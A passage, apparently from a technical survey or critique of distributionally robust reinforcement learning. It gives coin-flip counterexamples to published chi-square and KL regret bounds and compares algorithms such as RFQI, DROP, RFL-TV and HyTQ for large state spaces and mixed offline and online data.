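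A coin that always lands heads is at chi-square distance 1/0.5 − 1 = 1 from a fair one, so ρ = 1 allows every flip to come up heads. This is the worst case because the choice at the end is worth at most 1/2, while the safe state is worth 1. The agent then faces the choice in every worst-case episode, but in training it does so with probability 2^(−n), whatever policy it follows, so C_vr is 2^n.

No single transition in this task is rare. The worst case only doubles the probability of heads, but does so at every flip. It also uses only transitions that training can produce, so the condition in the later papers holds.

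With n = 20, training reaches the choice about once in a million episodes, so a thousand episodes have about a 0.1% chance of including it. Until training reaches the choice, the learner can't tell the two versions apart, as in the two-state example, and its losses in the two add up to 1/2 per episode. The expected robust regret after a thousand episodes is therefore at least about 250 in one of the versions, where the best robust value is only 1/2 per episode.

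This is still consistent with the chi-square bound. With a constant of 1 and no logarithms, the bound on regret after a thousand episodes is about 61,000, far more than any learner could incur. Longer chains contradict the bound. If the learner runs K = 2^n/10 episodes, it has about a 90% chance of never reaching the choice. When it never does, the regrets in the two versions add up to K/2, so at least one of them is at least K/4. In at least one version, the regret therefore has at least a 45% chance of being K/4 or more.

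| Coin flips | Episodes | Regret in one version, with probability at least 45% | Claimed bound, with constant 1 and no logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 105,000 | 26,000 | 627,000 |
| 40 | 110 billion | 27 billion | 2.3 billion |
| 60 | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 2.9 × 10¹⁶ | 5.2 × 10¹² |

The regret grows like 2^n and the claimed bound like n²·2^(n/2), so the regret exceeds the bound on a long enough chain, even with a larger constant or extra logarithms. Therefore, at radius 1, no algorithm can have a high-probability regret bound that grows like √K, is polynomial in S, A and H, and has a universal constant. The chi-square bound of Ghosh and colleagues is false as stated.

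The chain is equally hard for a KL set of radius log 2, about 0.69. This doesn't contradict the KL bound, because the assumption about λ excludes that radius. At a slightly smaller radius, the worst case still makes heads almost certain, but the factor e^(H²) is then more than large enough for the bound to hold.

### Where the chi-square proof fails

The chi-square proof in the first version of the paper has an error where it tracks the gap between the upper and lower estimates from one step to the next. ORBIT's proof uses C_vr at this point to account for the difference between worst-case and nominal transitions.

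Ghosh and colleagues instead drop the lower estimate and bound the gap by the nominal average of the upper estimate alone. They then treat the difference between that average and the gap in the learner's own episode as zero-mean noise, whose sum over K episodes would be of order √K. But the mean of this difference is positive and equals the nominal average of the lower estimate. In the coin-flip task, the first flip leads to the safe state half the time, and the lower estimate of that state approaches 1. The mean is then about 1/2 or more in every episode, so the sum grows in proportion to K.

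The proof also treats the factor (1+16√ρ/H)^H as a constant. At ρ = 1, this factor grows with the task length H but stays below e^16, or about 9 million, so it can't account for the missing 2^n.

In the KL proof, Ghosh and colleagues keep the lower estimate and replace the worst-case probabilities with nominal ones, which adds a factor of e^(H/λ) at each step. Over H steps, with λ at least 1, these factors multiply to at most e^(H²). The same calculation shows that C_vr can't exceed e^(H²) under their assumption about λ. The KL bound therefore replaces C_vr with a general upper limit that is usually far above its actual value.

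### How large a chi-square radius can be

A small chi-square radius does make online learning possible without an assumption on C_vr. For any transition probabilities P in the set,

Σ P(s′)²/P⁰(s′) = 1 + χ²(P‖P⁰) ≤ 1 + ρ.

The left-hand side is the nominal average of the squared ratio P/P⁰. Over a whole episode, these averages multiply to at most (1+ρ)^H. In the proof for ORBIT, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

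Σ q(s)b(s) ≤ √( Σ q(s)²/d(s) ) · √( Σ d(s)b(s)² ) ≤ √( (1+ρ)^H · Σ d(s)b(s)² ),

so (1+ρ)^H can take the place of C_vr in the main term of the regret. When ρ is at most 1/H, this factor is below e, or 2.72. For 20 steps, it is 2.7 at ρ = 0.05, about 3,300 at ρ = 0.5 and about a million at ρ = 1.

A variant of the chain shows that the exponential growth does occur. If the coin lands heads with probability 1/(1+ρ) instead of 1/2, a chi-square set of radius ρ again allows heads with certainty, while training reaches the final choice with probability (1+ρ)^(−n). So for any fixed radius, learning becomes exponentially hard as the chain grows. A user who wants a chi-square radius well above 1/H needs the task to have some further property, such as a moderate C_vr.

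For KL, if a coin lands heads with probability e^(−ρ), training reaches the choice with probability e^(−ρn), so long chains are again hard when ρ is well above 1/H. A small radius also limits C_vr less under KL than under chi-square. At ρ = 0.05, a KL set can raise a probability of one in a billion to about 0.0035, while a chi-square set can raise it only to about 0.000007.

The ORVIT experiments stay within the range where chi-square learning is feasible. Ghosh and colleagues tested ORVIT on a gambler's problem with a target of 20 and a four-by-four Frozen Lake, with horizons of 40 and 80, a chi-square radius of 0.05 and a KL radius of 0.1. They averaged results over ten runs of about 2,000 episodes. ORVIT had lower robust regret than UCB-VI in every setting. It also reached each level of accuracy in fewer episodes than UCB-VI or ORBIT, and its lead grew with the horizon.

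At a radius of 0.05, (1+ρ)^H is only 7 for 40 steps and 50 for 80. ORVIT's sharper bonus plausibly explains its lead over ORBIT, but the theory doesn't specify the bonus's constants, and the results may depend on them. The runs are too short to test the claimed rate. For Frozen Lake with 40 steps, the chi-square bound with a constant of 1 is about 590,000, but the regret over 2,000 episodes can't exceed 2,000. Even UCB-VI's robust regret grew more slowly than the number of episodes, which suggests the ordinary optimum was already close to robust in these tasks. Neither group tested a chi-square or KL set on a task built to have a large C_vr.

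## Large state spaces and the combination of offline with online data

DRVI-LCB, OPROVI-TV and ORBIT all count how often each state-action pair appears in the data. In Cart-Pole the state is four real numbers (the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and angular speed), so a learner almost never sees the same state twice and its counts stay at 0 or 1. Splitting each number into 50 intervals gives 6.25 million cells, or 12.5 million cell-action pairs because there are two possible pushes, and a finer grid leaves even fewer visits per cell.

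The usual remedy is function approximation, in which the learner picks its value estimates from a class F of functions, such as neural networks or weighted sums of features, so that data from one state also inform its estimates for similar states. The logarithm of the number of functions replaces SA in the sample bounds. For example, a weighted sum of 20 features with 1,000 possible settings for each weight gives 10⁶⁰ functions, whose natural logarithm is only about 138.

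### Why the worst-case backup is harder to fit

A backup is the update that computes Q(s,a) from the values of the next states. In ordinary learning, a single observed next state s′ gives an unbiased estimate of the backup, r + γV(s′). Least-squares regression on many such targets recovers their average for each state-action pair, even if no pair occurs twice. The robust backup takes a minimum over transition probabilities, so it is nonlinear in the nominal probabilities and a single sample gives a biased estimate.

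Suppose the next state is worth 1 or 0 with equal probability, no state is worth less than 0, and the TV radius is 0.3. The robust average is 0.2. A learner that applies the worst case to each observed transition separately gets 0.7 when the next state is worth 1 and 0 when it is worth 0, for an average of 0.35. This error would remain even if the learner had single samples from ten thousand similar state-action pairs.

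The one-dimensional TV formula can avoid this problem. For a fixed α and a lowest value of zero, it averages min(V(s′), α) − ρα over nominal next states, so one sampled next state gives an unbiased estimate. With α = 1, the two outcomes give 0.7 and −0.3, which average to the correct 0.2. But the best α differs between state-action pairs. It is the (1−ρ)-quantile of the next state's value, so for a pair that reaches the state worth 1 only 20% of the time, the best α is 0.

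The general formula also contains V_min, the lowest value over all possible states, which a tabular learner finds by scanning a list. With a neural network, finding this minimum is a hard optimisation problem, and it may occur at a state unlike any in the data, where the network's estimates are unreliable.

### Robust fitted Q-iteration

In 2022 Panaganti and colleagues addressed both difficulties for offline data with robust fitted Q-iteration (RFQI). The algorithm learns a second function g(s,a), from a class G, to supply the value of α at every pair. In each round it takes V(s′) to be the largest current Q(s′,b) over the actions b. It then chooses the g that minimises the dataset average of

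(g(s,a) − V(s′))₊ − (1−ρ)·g(s,a),

where (x)₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Finally, it fits a new Q by least squares to the targets

r(s,a) + γ·[ min(V(s′), g(s,a)) − ρ·g(s,a) ].

The first step is a quantile regression. Each state-action pair has its own uncertainty set, so the best α at one pair doesn't depend on the others, and one fit can replace a separate minimisation at every pair. V_min is missing from both formulas because a fail state fixes it at zero.

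The guarantee requires completeness, meaning that F contains, at least approximately, the robust backup of each of its own functions. G must also closely approximate the right quantiles. The dataset must cover whatever any policy visits, but only in the nominal environment, because with a fail state the worst case visits no other state more often than the nominal environment does. Covering only what the optimal policy visits would not be enough, since RFQI has no pessimism and may choose an action just because the fitted function overestimates its value where data are missing.

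Panaganti, Wierman and Mazumdar (2024), in *Model-Free Robust φ-Divergence Reinforcement Learning Using Both Offline and Online Data*, restate this guarantee. It amounts to about

B²·log(|F||G|)/(ρ²(1−γ)⁶ε²)

transitions, where B is the largest ratio of any policy's nominal visits to the data's. The count grows without limit as ρ shrinks, although the problem then becomes the ordinary one. The likely cause is that the proof lets g range up to 2/(ρ(1−γ)). The best α never exceeds the largest possible value, 1/(1−γ), so a narrower range would do.

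RFQI outperformed the competing methods on standard control benchmarks, including Cart-Pole and Hopper. The 2024 paper extends it to KL, chi-square and other distances. The resulting algorithm, RPQ, replaces the fixed uncertainty set with a penalty of weight λ. RPQ needs much broader data coverage than RFQI. Its dataset must cover every policy in every environment whose divergence from the nominal one is at most 1/(λ(1−γ)) at each state-action pair, because those distances can make ordinary states more common in the worst case.

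### Linear models

The simplest function class, weighted sums of d features, usually fails the completeness condition, because the robust backup of such a sum is not itself a weighted sum of the features. Papers on linear models get around this by restricting the environment and the uncertainty set together. Wang, Shi and Chi (2024), in *Sample Complexity of Offline Distributionally Robust Linear Markov Decision Processes*, assume that every pair's next-state distribution is a mixture of d unknown base distributions μ_i with known weights φ_i(s,a). Each base distribution may then shift by a TV distance of up to ρ, independently of the others. The worst-case average at (s,a) becomes

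Σ over i of φ_i(s,a) · (the lowest average of V over distributions within ρ of μ_i),

which is again linear in the features. The planner solves d minimisations per step, however many states there are.

The resulting uncertainty set is smaller than the usual one. Every member lies within TV distance ρ of the nominal environment at each pair, but one pair can change only if a base distribution changes, which also affects every other pair that uses it. A fault that occurs in just one state may therefore fall outside the set.

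For offline data, Wang and colleagues propose DROP, a pessimistic method that needs about C·d²H⁴/ε² episodes, where C is a clipped coverage coefficient for features instead of states. DROP improves by at least a factor of d on an earlier bound for the linear setting from Blanchet and colleagues, which had d⁴ and a different coefficient. A variant, DROP-V, gives more weight to transitions whose outcomes vary less. This lowers the error bound by at least a factor of √H, but requires the data to cover all the features.

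Feature coverage lets a learner plan for a state it has never seen, if its data from other states involve the same base distributions. Unlike an ordinary linear learner, a robust learner also needs data with different mixtures of the base distributions, so that it can tell them apart. Suppose every state-action pair mixes two base distributions half and half, and the next state is worth 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. If each base distribution is itself an even mix of the two values, a radius of 0.3 lowers both averages from 0.5 to 0.2, so the robust average is 0.2. If the first always leads to 1 and the second always to 0, the worst case lowers the first to 0.7 and leaves the second at 0, so the robust average is 0.35. The data look the same in both cases, so they give an ordinary learner the overall average it needs, 0.5, but don't determine the robust average.

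Online learners face the same difficulty. Liu and Xu's *Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* introduced online learning for this linear model with TV sets and a fail state. Liu, Wang and Xu then sharpened the bounds in *Upper and Lower Bounds for Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*. These methods use regression on features where a tabular learner would use counts. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Online Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, put the best regret in this line of work at about

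d·H·min{H, 1/ρ}·√K,

with a lower bound that is smaller by a factor of √H. According to *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation*, these linear results rely on strong coverage conditions. That fits the example of the two base distributions, where a learner whose policies all produce the same mixture could run any number of episodes without separating them.

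Converting the linear method's regret bound into a guarantee for a final policy gives d²H²·min{H, 1/ρ}²/ε² episodes. This is fewer than OPROVI-TV needs in the tabular setting when the number of state-action pairs, SA, exceeds d²·min{H, 1/ρ}. With d = 20 features, H = 20 steps and ρ = 0.2, that threshold is 2,000 state-action pairs.

### General function classes online

In December 2025, Ghosh and colleagues extended online learning with TV sets to general function classes. Their algorithm, RFL-TV, keeps a confidence set of value functions whose squared robust backup errors on the data so far are close to the smallest achievable. At the start of each episode, it picks the function in the set that predicts the highest return from the initial state and follows the corresponding policy. If that prediction is too high, the new data tend to reveal the error, and the algorithm then removes the function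 from the set. Like RFQI, RFL-TV estimates the backups with a second function g, but it uses data collected by its own changing policies.

The first version of the paper assumes completeness, fail states and a finite robust coverability coefficient, which is the same quantity as C_vr. The regret is then of order

C_vr·H²·min{H, 1/ρ}·√(log(|F||G|)·K),

plus a term for how far G falls short of the right quantiles. The theorem adds that shortfall only once, which can't be right in general. If G contained only the zero function, the learner would ignore everything after the next reward in every episode, and its regret could grow linearly. The bound is therefore credible only when G contains the right quantiles or comes so close that the error hardly matters over K episodes.

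Ghosh and colleagues also state that fail states guarantee a finite coefficient, but C_vr is infinite for the robot that falls only in the worst case, even though the fallen state is a fail state. Leaving fail states out of the maximum would fix this, provided every function in F gives them a value of zero. The remaining ratio is then at most 1, so with TV sets the coefficient could be dropped from the bound.

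A revised version does drop it. In its place, the bound contains a robust Bellman–Eluder dimension, which roughly measures how often a function can fit all earlier data and still have a large backup error on new data. The revision also covers chi-square and KL sets, with no coverage coefficient for either. For a chi-square set in the tabular case, it gives

H⁵(1+√ρ)²S²A²/ε²

transitions. The coin-flip chain contradicts this count. With 60 flips, ρ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the formula allows about 380 billion episodes, but training reaches the final choice only once in 10¹⁸. Until it does, the learner loses at least 1/4 in one of the two versions. Either the dimension can be far larger than the S²A² that Ghosh and colleagues assign to tabular problems, or the general bound is wrong. The KL count has a separate problem. It is proportional to ρ², so it falls to zero as ρ does, although the learner then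 still has to solve the ordinary problem.

Ghosh and colleagues tested the TV method, RFL-TV, on Cart-Pole. They trained neural networks for 500 episodes in the nominal environment, then changed the physics or replaced some actions with random ones. When the pole was between a quarter and twice its normal length, RFL-TV's return stayed near the maximum of 500, while the best non-robust method ranged from about 330 to 480. When 20% to 50% of actions were random, RFL-TV earned roughly 15% to 30% more than the best non-robust method. These results are averages over three training runs. Ghosh and colleagues chose RFL-TV's radius and a second parameter, which loosens its fit, separately for each kind of change, which favours their method. They also explored by taking random actions at a declining rate instead of searching a confidence set, so the results support the robust backup more than the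 exploration method.

### Several players

The 2026 multi-agent paper applies the same approach to games, in which each player has its own uncertainty set and the goal is an equilibrium. Its algorithm, RoMEX-φ, estimates every player's robust value under each candidate joint policy and subtracts a penalty for functions that fit the data poorly. It then treats the results as payoffs in a one-shot game, computes an equilibrium and runs that equilibrium for one episode.

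The regret bound rests on a new quantity, the robust multi-agent decoupling coefficient, or robust MADC. This is the smallest d such that, for every weight w > 0,

total prediction error ≤ (total training error)/w + w·d + c·H·d,

where c is a constant. The prediction error in an episode is the difference between the estimated and the true robust value. The training error is the squared backup error on the state-action pairs that earlier policies visit in the nominal environment. A small d means that a function which fits the nominal data also predicts worst-case returns well. For TV sets the sample count has a second coverage factor, the square of a coefficient for the mismatch between worst-case and nominal visits. For chi-square and KL sets, the count relies on the robust MADC alone.

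The paper states that the robust MADC in tabular games is about S times the number of joint actions, up to logarithms. The coin-flip chain, treated as a one-player game, is a counterexample for chi-square sets. If a value function is wrong by 1/2 at the final choice and correct elsewhere, and the policy takes the overrated action, the prediction error is 1/2 in every episode, because the worst case always reaches that choice. The squared training error is only 2^(−n)/4 for each earlier episode. Over a long run, the definition then requires d to be at least about 2ⁿ/2, which is about 500,000 for 20 flips, while S times A is 8. The regret bound in terms of the robust MADC may still be correct, but the tabular sample counts for chi-square sets are not.

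The paper also describes its bound as free of explicit dependence on the number of states, but the bound includes the logarithm of the number of deterministic joint policies. If players can choose any action in any state at any step, that logarithm grows in proportion to SH. With four players, five actions each, 1,000 states and 10 steps, it is about 64,000. The algorithm also evaluates each of those joint policies before every episode, so it is practical only for a much smaller class of policies.

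In the experiments, each player learns independently, which avoids this enumeration. Four players choose between a safe action and a risky one that can lead to a trap, and the trap becomes more likely at deployment. Without a shift, the non-robust method had an average return of 0.392 and the robust method 0.338. With a shift of 0.4, the non-robust return fell to 0.063 and the robust return to 0.277.

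### HyTQ: offline and fresh data together

Panaganti, Wierman and Mazumdar's second algorithm, HyTQ, starts with an offline dataset and adds new episodes from the nominal environment. It uses the penalised objective described for ORBIT instead of a fixed uncertainty set. The penalty is the TV distance weighted by λ, so a smaller λ gives more protection.

When the fail state has value zero, the backup is an ordinary average of next-state values, each capped at λ. HyTQ still fits a dual function g with values between 0 and λ, as RFQI fits its quantiles, but the best g is the constant λ. A learner could therefore skip fitting g and run ordinary regression on the capped values.

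Panaganti and colleagues relate the two forms of robustness for TV by setting λ = 1/ρ. Their offline bounds then match, but the two problems are not equivalent. In the example with next states worth 1 and 0, an uncertainty set of radius 0.3 lowers the average from 0.5 to 0.2. A penalty of weight 1/0.3, or about 3.3, leaves the average at 0.5 because neither value exceeds that weight.

In each round, HyTQ runs the policy that looks best under its current estimates and adds one new transition for each step to the data. It then refits its functions on the combined offline and online data, working from the last step back to the first. It uses no exploration bonus, pessimistic penalty or confidence set.

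The proof shows why HyTQ can do without them. It splits the learner's shortfall into two parts:

- how much the learner underrates the path of the optimal robust policy
- how much the learner overrates the path of the policy it is running

Offline data limit the first part if they cover what the optimal policy does. New episodes limit the second part, because the learner visits the states whose value it has overestimated and sees what happens there.

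The corridor of 20 rooms, with its single reward at the end, shows how offline and online data complement each other if the wrong action now drops the agent into a pit that it can't leave. An online learner that acts at random still almost never reaches the reward. An offline dataset of successful runs contains the right action in every room but no transition into a pit, so a method without pessimism might overrate the wrong action and choose it. A learner with both kinds of data would try an overrated action, fall into the pit and correct its estimate, which at worst takes about 20 failed episodes, one for each room. The offline data thus remove most of the need for exploration, and the online data add the missing transitions that the learner encounters through its own mistakes.

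HyTQ's coverage requirement is the transfer coefficient C(π*). For every function f in the class, it bounds the ratio

(total backup error of f along the optimal robust policy's path) / (total absolute backup error of f on the offline data),

where the errors in the numerator are signed, so only underestimates raise it. Both sums use the nominal environment. This is weaker than a limit on the ratio of visits, because a state missing from the data does no harm if every function that fits the data is also accurate there. RFQI, by comparison, needs data that cover every policy.

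The fail state must exist at every step, give no reward and remain inescapable under every change the worst case can make. Panaganti and colleagues also assume completeness and a bilinear structure of dimension d, which limits how many different ways backup errors can vary between policies. Under these conditions HyTQ needs about

max{C(π*)², 1}·d·H³(λ+H)²·log²(|F||G|)/ε²

samples. An excellent offline dataset lowers this count only until C(π*) reaches 1.

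The next table compares the bounds for linear models, measured in transitions and ignoring constants and logarithms. The numbers are for d = 20, H = 20, ρ = 0.2 and λ = 5, with every coverage coefficient set to 1.

| Method | Data | Transitions × ε² | Example | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Offline | C·d²H⁵ | 1.3 billion | Data cover the optimal robust policy's features across the uncertainty set |
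| Liu, Wang and Xu | Online | d²H³·min{H, 1/ρ}² | 80 million | Fail state, varied features |
| RFL-TV, revised | Online | d²H⁵·min{H, 1/ρ}² | 32 billion | Fail states, small robust Bellman–Eluder dimension |
| HyTQ | Both | max{C(π*)², 1}·d³H³(λ+H)² | 40 billion | Fail state, small C(π*) |

On these bounds, HyTQ needs more data than methods with less access. Ghosh and colleagues point out that their rate is better than HyTQ's even though their method uses no offline dataset. That is true in this example, but the order reverses with fewer than 16 features, and the two methods solve different robust problems. The table doesn't show that offline data are useless, because the bounds come from different proofs and none is known to be tight for mixed data. HyTQ has a clearer advantage in computation. Each round requires solving two standard fitting problems for every step of the horizon, whereas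 RFL-TV in its theoretical form has to search a confidence set for the most optimistic function.

HyTQ works only with total variation (TV) distance. Panaganti and colleagues found that for other distances their approach would need online samples from the worst-case environment, or would give bounds exponential in the horizon. Adding online episodes from the nominal environment to offline data from the same environment does not solve this, because a road that closes in 0.1% of training episodes is rare in both.

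Offline records could help more if some of them started from other states, as in tests that begin with a box on the warehouse floor. HyTQ can use such records in its regressions, but its guarantee doesn't cover the warehouse task, because a dropped box is not a fail state. The transfer coefficient also doesn't reflect the benefit of these records, since it measures errors only along the path the optimal policy follows under the nominal model, where boxes never fall.
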